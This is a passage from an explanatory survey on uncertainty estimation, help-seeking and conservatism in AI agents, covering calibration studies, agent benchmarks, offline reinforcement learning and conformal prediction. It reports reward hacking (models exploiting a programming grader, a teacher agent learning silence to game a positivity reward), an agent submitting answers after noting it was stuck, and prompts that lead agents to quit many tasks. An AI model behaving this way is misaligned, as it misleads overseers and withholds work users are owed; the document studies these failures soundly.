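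Designers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes little computation and works when a provider doesn't release token probabilities, but nothing guarantees that the number reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues used a related measure called P(True). They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and the measure improved when the model was first shown several of its other attempts.

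A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It can detect only what the activations contain, and its training examples may not cover the situations an agent will meet. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, it could partly tell which arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks the model could do, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. It might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, they compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the classifiers had learned something about their own models, though not much.

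### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among samples shows that a model is consistent, not that it is right. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, and "Istanbul" ten times when asked for the capital of Turkey. Both sets have a semantic entropy of 0, although Istanbul is wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would not help.

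The four value networks that all gave estimates near 8 were at least separate networks, whereas samples from one language model all come from a single hypothesis. The entropy decomposition therefore counts all the variation among those samples as aleatoric. This variation can still reflect ignorance, because a model trained to predict text should spread probability over several answers when it can't determine the right one. But if the model has learned a common misconception in training, its samples can agree on the wrong answer.

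*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer across random samples. Such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Four representative types of error detector, including some that don't rely on agreement between samples, all struggled to detect them. A probe that also used a second language model did better. This fits the finding that reward models shared fewer errors when they were pretrained separately.

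Some confident errors don't come from missing knowledge. *HACK* (2025) first checks whether a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly. If it does, the researchers try other prompts with the same meaning. An error on one of these prompts shows that the model can fail to use knowledge it has, and the paper singles out the errors made with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that confident errors of this kind recur in different settings and that existing remedies have limited effect. Even a perfect estimate of the model's missing knowledge could fail to flag these errors, because the model has the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

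Confidence scores can also contradict one another. Anyone who thinks a film came out in November 2001 should be at least as sure that it came out in 2001. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error left these contradictions unchanged.

### Token probabilities after chat training

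Researchers have reported both that language models are well calibrated and that they are overconfident. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of model. Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. Calibration became significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. This is worrying for a cautious agent, which often needs to recognise that none of the usual answers fits.

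Chat models go through further training that turns them into assistants, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 of them, from the small Falcon 7B to GPT-4o, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most gave their answers a probability above 95% even in groups of questions where only 60% of the answers were right. Stronger models were no better calibrated, with a correlation of only −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error.

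The probabilities still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Falcon 7B got 29% of questions right, and its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.525, close to chance. GPT-4o got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.842. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81.

However, models with similar accuracy can still differ in how well their probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. Four of the models answered between 67% and 70% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for SOLAR 10.7B and Mixtral to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even with GPT-4o, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen right one about one time in six.

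Plaut and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2, and declining earned 0. If p is the chance of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − 2(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A calibrated model could use two thirds as its threshold, but an overconfident one would answer far too often. Plaut and colleagues therefore chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per hundred questions, while GPT-4o, which made fewer errors to begin with, went from 59.9 to 61.4. Some of the largest gains mean little. Llama 2 7B improved from −79.0 to −1.5, which is still worse than never answering.

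A temperature adjustment can correct overconfidence by dividing all the logits by the same number. On questions with two options, dividing by 2 turns 99% into 91% and 95% into 81%, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple adjustment of this kind made models trained with human feedback fairly well calibrated on several tests.

Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the uncertainty information in a model without erasing it. He reports that the probabilities of base models also predict which answers are right, and do so better in more capable models. The evidence from chat models comes from multiple-choice questions and doesn't cover reasoning models, because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for models such as o1.

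### Confidence over a whole task

An agent makes many decisions in one task, so a confidence score that works for a single answer may not predict whether the task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by combining each confidence measure over everything the agent wrote during a task. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling failed tasks from successful ones.

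| Agent and type of task | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Several results are close to chance, and the measures correlated significantly with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its scores there are not very informative. These results are much weaker than GPT-4o's on multiple-choice questions, although the models and measures differ.

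Averaging confidence across steps may be part of the problem, because one bad decision can ruin a task. If an agent has 99% confidence at 39 steps and 50% at the step where it cancels the wrong booking, its average confidence is still about 98%. Oh and colleagues also point out that agents accumulate long and often noisy records as they work, which can inflate stated confidence. Repeated sampling would avoid some of these faults but takes too much computation over many steps.

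Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of adding or averaging uncertainty over steps in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents*, an earlier version of the work. This practice treats a question to the user as one more uncertain step, even though the reply may remove uncertainty. An agent that reasons by itself can then seem more confident than one that asks, even though it is less likely to do what the user wants. They propose subtracting the information that each reply gives about the user's request. If a user could want any of four flights, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and a reply that rules out two of the flights removes 1 bit. The proposal is a prototype and requires someone to specify which actions count as reducing uncertainty.

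### Missing instructions

An agent booking a flight may be uncertain about the airline's rules or about which flight the user wants. It can look up the rules, and a better-trained model might already know them, but general training can't reveal which flight this user wants. A low confidence score doesn't show which kind of information is missing, so the agent can't tell from the score whether to search or ask the user.

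An agent can also fail to notice that a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". If the agent assumes that quick means under three seconds, the rest of the database query is routine, so the agent can write almost every token with high confidence.

For *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created gaps like this one by removing or obscuring information in 300 tasks that leading models could already solve. Half of the tasks are in software engineering and half involve writing database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, an average of 3.8 per task. A necessary value is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and the instructions contradict each other in 22%. An agent can ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human supplies the information only if the question targets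 one of the gaps, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

The main result is that success drops from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agent has to decide whether to ask. These ranges cover both kinds of task, which the table lists separately. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant.

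| Agent | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Software engineering* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
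| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in scores overstates the agents' weakness because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's result on database queries. Recall is therefore a better measure of how well an agent notices missing information, but the agents still missed between 39% and 86% of the gaps.

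Many of the gaps in the instructions become visible only during the work. When Claude had the instructions for the database tasks but could not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A confidence check at the start of a task would therefore miss most of the gaps. Because every task in the benchmark contains gaps, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agents would interrupt a user whose instructions were complete.

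### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found that the patterns differed by model family. The GPT models rarely seemed to detect that anything was missing. On database tasks, they chose the right tool but the wrong parameters in 73% to 93% of their tool-use failures, and giving them the option to ask changed little.

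In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to follow the user's intent, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would not have been enough in these cases, because Claude had already recognized the problem and did not act on it. Claude needs a rule or training that makes it ask the user when it notices it is stuck, whereas the GPT models apparently need better uncertainty estimates.

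This comparison relies on what the agents wrote and did. The GPT models' activations might contain signs of the missing information that did not appear in their reasoning, just as a chat model's token probabilities can contain information that is not apparent from its confident wording. Trinh and colleagues did not test for such signs.

Training can improve both noticing and asking. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, each useful question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking when

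0.55 · p > 0.1 · (1 − p)

where p is the chance that it targets a new gap. The break-even point is about 15%. The designers thus set a threshold for asking through the reward, and the model has to learn to estimate p for itself.

Trinh and colleagues trained models on 120 tasks and tested them on 30 others in each domain. Recall, precision and task success all improved. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. The transfer between domains supports this, but both sets of tasks came from the same designers and followed the same pattern of hidden gaps, so the model may have learned partly to expect such gaps.

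### Telling agents to quit

A simpler intervention is to tell the agent in its prompt when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' instructions were harmless but incomplete. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent risks letting in the wrong person.

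A short version of the prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. A longer version required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information, or knew too little to judge the risks. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the short version raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01, while the longer one raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table gives some results for the longer version.

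| Agent | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

Helpfulness fell by 0.03 on average, but the results differed between proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained only 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, but most of them rarely quit. Models that follow the instruction therefore lose more helpfulness than the overall average.

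Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of the tasks but lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is probably true on the benchmark, because its simulator is designed to create situations in which agents tend to fail. On everyday tasks, where fewer situations are dangerous, an agent that quit whenever it could not rule out negative consequences might give up much useful work.

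It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from quitting. The longer prompt tells the agent to act "carefully and safely", which could change its behaviour even when it finishes the task. Llama 3.3 70B quit only 3 of the 144 tasks. Even if each of those had gone from the lowest safety score to the highest, its average would have risen by 0.06, about half of the actual gain. The rest must have come from the wording or random variation between runs. Plaut, who worked on the study, acknowledges that it did not control for the wording and plans to add a prompt that stresses safety without mentioning the option to quit.

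## Methods that limit behaviour without estimating uncertainty

Designers can also restrict what the agent does without estimating its uncertainty. In offline reinforcement learning, this usually means keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour. The agent then rarely picks an unfamiliar action, so the unknown error in its value estimates for those actions matters less.

### Three ways to stay near the data

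Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a standard algorithm called TD3 to recorded data by changing only a few lines of code. TD3 trains a policy π to choose the action with the highest estimated value. Their version, TD3+BC, also subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action a:

policy maximises λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

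BC stands for behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation of the records. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average magnitude of the value estimates, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't change the balance between the two terms.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the coffee robot's value estimate rises by 3 per unit of speed. If the value estimates average 5, then λ is 0.5, and TD3+BC chooses a speed 0.75 units above the recorded one. Beyond that point, the penalty for moving away from the recorded speed grows faster than the weighted value estimate. The robot chooses the same speed whether the faster reach is safe or dangerous.

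On 15 data sets for simulated running and walking robots, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for imitation alone. CQL, a more complicated method, scored 764 and took more than four hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC.

CQL changes the value estimates instead of the policy's objective. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss:

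loss = α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + usual prediction error

The usual error ties the values of recorded actions to their targets. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the added term therefore mostly lowers the values of actions outside the data. In a table of values, a single update gives

Q(a) = target − α · ( policy's probability of a / recorded share of a − 1 )

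If the policy reaches fast 90% of the time but only 10% of the recorded reaches are fast, the value of reaching fast drops by 8α. The value of reaching slowly, for which the percentages are reversed, rises by about 0.9α.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required α depends on the sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. The proof therefore still needs a bound on what the data leave unknown, but the designers use a constant instead. The formula contains only proportions, so one fast reach in ten records leads to the same reduction as 100,000 fast reaches in a million.

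IQL avoids the question by never evaluating an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with V, an estimate of nearly the highest value among the recorded actions. They obtain V by penalising estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high, in the ratio τ to 1 − τ. If half the recorded reaches are worth 5 and half are worth 1, then

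V = 1 + 4τ

which is the plain average of 3 at τ = 0.5, 4.6 at τ = 0.9 and 4.96 at τ = 0.99. A separate network averages over chance outcomes beforehand, so one lucky result does not make a bad action look good.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β · (Q − V)). With β = 1, a reach worth 5 counts about 55 times as much as a reach worth 1. The robot can therefore do better on average than its records, even though it imitates only recorded actions.

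These methods still estimate uncertainty to some degree. Their usual versions train two value networks and use the lower estimate. This amounts to subtracting about 0.6 standard deviations from the mean estimate, according to An and colleagues' formula.

### A like-for-like comparison

Published scores for offline methods are hard to compare because researchers often tune them by testing many versions in the real task. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote ten methods in a common style, fixed the range of settings for each, and counted every trial run used to choose among the trained policies. They used nine data sets from walking, hand manipulation, kitchen and maze tasks.

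No method did well everywhere. ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC that applies the imitation penalty to the value estimates as well as the policy, came first on five data sets for at least one number of trial runs, and IQL on four. Three methods that use an ensemble of dynamics models, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, failed to beat plain imitation on any task other than walking and running, the only tasks on which their inventors had tested them.

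Jackson and colleagues also checked their code on the standard walking and running tasks. The table gives the average score over three robots for each kind of recording, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

| Method | Ensemble penalty | Expert | Medium-expert | Medium | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | No | 104 | 74 | 54 | 29 | 3 |
| TD3+BC | No | 106 | 103 | 65 | 58 | 7 |
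| ReBRAC | No | 109 | 108 | 84 | 72 | 14 |
| IQL | No | 105 | 104 | 66 | 67 | 8 |
| CQL | No | 2 | 56 | 53 | 79 | 21 |
| SAC-N | Yes | 65 | 103 | 76 | 81 | 25 |
| EDAC | Yes | 29 | 109 | 76 | 81 | 14 |
| MOPO | Yes | 40 | 72 | 67 | 56 | 22 |

Staying close to the data works best when the data come from an expert, since the agent then has to do almost nothing but copy. When the data are mixed or random, the agent can gain more by departing from them, and SAC-N did better than ReBRAC. CQL's score of 2 on expert data may be due more to the implementation than to the method, because Fujimoto and Gu measured an average of 99 on such data with the original code.

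The penalties in the dynamics-model methods may not fully explain their poor results. When Jackson and colleagues trained ReBRAC's policy inside MOPO's learned model, the combination beat the earlier dynamics-model methods on six of the nine data sets and tied with MOPO on the other three. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that selective uncertainty penalties beat IQL and other rivals, but the method's inventors made this comparison themselves.

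Other recent work still estimates uncertainty but gives it a smaller role. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that strong penalties generally hurt and drops the penalty, but it keeps an ensemble of 100 models and ends an imagined run when their uncertainty gets too high. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) restricts the policy more tightly the further its action lies outside the data. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) adds to ReBRAC a measure of how much two value networks disagree about the policy's improvement on the recorded action.

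Designers must also choose how strong a fixed restriction should be, usually through trial runs, which may be unsafe. A few runs can also mislead them. On one hopping-robot data set, some ReBRAC policies did better than the others in their best runs but worse on average, so the first few tests made a wrong choice more likely.

### Known actions in unknown situations

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation error by restricting which actions the agent takes in situations like those in its training data. If a robot's data covers only clear tables, there is no recorded action to stay close to when a table has a vase on it. The policy network still returns an action, quite possibly the same reach that worked on clear tables. A robot trained with IQL could therefore break the vase, even though its training never evaluated an unrecorded action.

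Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that, although training never needs the value of a situation outside the records, the finished policy may still meet such situations. Fujimoto and Gu found that all the offline-trained policies they examined, including their own, did much worse in some episodes than in others, whereas policies trained by acting in the task were steady. They suspect that the offline-trained policies generalise poorly to unseen situations, but they did not test that explanation.

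Imitation gives some indirect protection, because an agent that stays near the recorded behaviour is less likely to reach unfamiliar situations than one that pursues actions it overrates. This doesn't help when something other than the agent causes the unfamiliar situation, as when the owner puts a vase on the table.

### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models use a similar restriction. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

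objective = average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(policy's probability / reference's probability) over the policy's outputs. If the policy always writes the same answer, and the reference model would write it one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An answer that the reference model would never write carries an infinite penalty.

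*GARDO* (2025), which applies such penalties to image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under this objective:

probability of x ∝ reference probability of x · exp(reward(x) / β)

When the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, how often the policy writes one relative to the other depends only on their rewards. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, the policy writes the higher-scoring answer 148 times as often, even if it scores higher only because the reward is wrong.

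Recent experiments show how hard it is to set the strength of a KL penalty. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model learned to exploit the grader in a programming task more than 96% of the time under every KL penalty tested. The exploits reused many tokens and short patterns from the reference model, so they departed from it very little. Another method, which compared whole outputs with human examples, reduced the rate to 1%. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger penalty suppressed such exploits, but largely by preventing useful learning. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

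*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that developers have recently generally dropped the penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers, to allow larger changes, although some keep it for stability.

### Why a small departure can be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty has a deeper flaw. Designers want the agent to act like people they trust, but the penalty only keeps it close to a reference model's predictions of what those people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to actions they would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. Suppose the coffee robot's reference model gives pushing the vase aside a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for pushing it aside is then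 6.9 nats, whereas a penalty measured against the owner, who would never do it, would be infinite.

Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted people and gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose total departure from the imitator is, up to a constant factor, at most

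d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the agent's utility function, v is the value the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted people behave or on how long the agent acts.

The proof gives each model of the trusted people a twin that behaves identically until E and then maximises reward. Like the twins that made Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent cautious, these keep a fixed share of belief until E happens. But here the agent selects the most rewarding behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out, which the twins supply.

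If E is the first appearance of a vase and the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the original's, the twin's share is about one in a million. The total penalty for switching to the twin's behaviour is about 14 nats, however long the robot then continues. Over 10,000 steps that averages 0.0014 nats per step, which would look negligible.

More training data helps very little. It only increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

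### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive it sounded. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead of a penalty.

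With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence because that had become the pattern. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same change, with moderate success.

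Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

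The experiment tests only part of the theory. It had only six successful training runs, and a seventh was excluded because the agent had learned too little. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity does not come from maximising reward, as it does for the theorem's policies. The experiment also did not compare familiar with unprecedented situations. It does show that an agent can use a small budget to move a predictive model into a simple pattern and then stay in that pattern.

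Their proposed remedy is to replace the reference model with the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021. Because it uses the lowest probability among its leading models, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted people would give it, as long as the true model of those people is among them. Then

KL(policy ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ trusted people)

so a budget measured against the imitator restricts the agent at least as much as the same budget measured against the people themselves. If one leading model gives pushing the vase a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the true one gives it 0, the agent can't push it at any price. When too little probability remains for any action, the agent should ask for help.

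This remedy requires an uncertainty estimate again, since the imitator is cautious only where its leading models make different predictions. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where catastrophes are possible unless there is strong reason to think it covers all the relevant explanations.

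### Asking at random or on a schedule

A help-seeking agent can drop the estimate by asking at random. If it asks with probability q at each step, the chance of at least one request during a window of n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A window here means the steps during which the mentor could still prevent or repair the harm.

| Length of the window | Covered if the agent asks on 1% of steps | Covered if it asks on 10% | Share of steps needed to cover 99% of windows |
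|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 65% | 37% |
| 50 steps | 39% | 99.5% | 9% |
| 100 steps | 63% | over 99.9% | 4.5% |

A fixed schedule covers long windows better than random requests do. An agent that asks at every tenth step makes exactly one request in any ten-step window, so it covers all such windows, compared with 65% for an agent that asks at each step with probability 10%. The fixed schedule still covers only 10% of single fatal steps that come at random times, and it may cover none if they recur at regular intervals between requests.

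Asking for help without estimating uncertainty can therefore be enough when errors are slow or reversible. If the coffee robot puts mugs in the wrong cupboard, the owner can correct it whenever it asks in the next hundred steps. Random requests also did well in CoinRun, where running past the coin did no harm. But when a single step is fatal, a robot that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 90% chance of taking that step without asking.

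The mentor must also be able to answer many requests. In the earlier example with 100 hazardous steps among 100,000, a trigger made 5,090 requests and caught 95 of the hazards. The same number of random requests would catch about five. Random requests don't become rarer as the agent learns unless the designers lower the rate.

These methods can protect against dangers that an uncertainty estimate misses. If an ensemble mistakes a vase for empty space, it never triggers a request for help, but a robot that also asks with 10% probability at each step has a 65% chance of calling its owner during a ten-step approach. The call helps only if the owner notices the danger in time and moves the vase or keeps control until the robot is past it.

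## Methods with formal guarantees

Random requests for help and penalties for leaving the data can reduce harm, but they don't guarantee that any particular unfamiliar step is safe. Some methods have a proven limit on how often the agent fails, how often it asks for help, or both. Each proof needs an assumption, and in several cases that assumption already gives the agent a way to detect its ignorance.

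### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the designer chooses. The designer collects N calibration cases with known answers and gives each case a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right answer

With N cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 99 cases and 10% allowed error, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 1 − q.

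Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7, so an answer is included in the set if it has at least 30% confidence. If the coffee robot assigns 55% confidence to reaching around the vase, 35% to reaching through it and 10% to stopping, the set contains both ways of reaching.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer is in the set. A poor model produces larger sets, but they contain the right answer just as often.

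The 100 cases must, however, be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one source meet this condition, but 99 clear tables followed by a table with a vase do not, because the vase always comes last. Conformal prediction assumes that no new kind of situation will occur, so it doesn't help an agent detect one.

The 90% is also an average over cases. Suppose that, both in calibration and in use, 950 of every 1,000 tables are clear and 50 have a vase. If the sets contain the right answer for 900 of the clear tables and for none of the other 100 tables, coverage is 90%, although the robot is wrong about every vase. Higher-order calibration has the same weakness, since it also averages over questions.

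### A robot that asks when several plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. In its system, KnowNo, the model writes four candidate plans, and a fifth option, "an option not listed here", is added. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is best, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as its confidence. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, a human chooses. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, should end up with both plans in its set and ask.

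In longer tasks, the robot's early choices affect the situations it faces later, so individual steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step as its confidence in the task. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of plans.

KnowNo also accounts for the chance that the calibration data are unrepresentative. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of a threshold calibrated for 90% typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. KnowNo uses 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that at least 99% of possible calibration sets would produce a threshold that reaches the target coverage. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

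The table gives results for two tasks with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a limit. Ren and colleagues tuned this limit so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

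| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

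KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests for help than Simple Set, but on the food task it still asked at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, it completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

A weaker language model led to more requests but not more errors. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the planner asked in 86% of kitchen tasks and still found a correct plan in 87%. The main attraction of the method is that designers need to trust only the calibration data, not the model's confidence.

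The guarantee also assumes that the human answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects. If the robot's object detector leaves out the vase, the language model can't take it into account. Calibration would reveal such an omission only if the calibration cases included vases.

Under distribution shift, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of new cases. If 5% of tables are of a new kind, the robot may be wrong about every one of them while overall coverage falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The alarm thresholds of the failure detector *SAFE* rest on a similar principle and have the same weakness. Recalibration is fairly quick, since labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues between 1.5 and 4 hours, but designers have to know that the cases have changed and need examples of the new ones.

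### Learners that may decline to answer

Other guarantees hold even if the inputs change without warning. In Li, Littman and Walsh's KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". When it says it does not know, it receives the right answer.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is true, and answers only when all the rules it hasn't eliminated agree. It will never be wrong, whatever order the inputs come in. Each time it says "I don't know", it is told the right answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so it can decline at most 999 times.

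This learner always detects when it doesn't know the answer, but only because the true rule is on its list. If all 1,000 rules ignore vases, they all give the same answer for a table with a vase, and the learner answers wrongly instead of asking. A longer list is safer but can require more questions. With 20 yes/no features and every possible rule on the list, the learner has to ask about each of the 1,048,576 combinations, because the answer for one combination doesn't help it predict any other.

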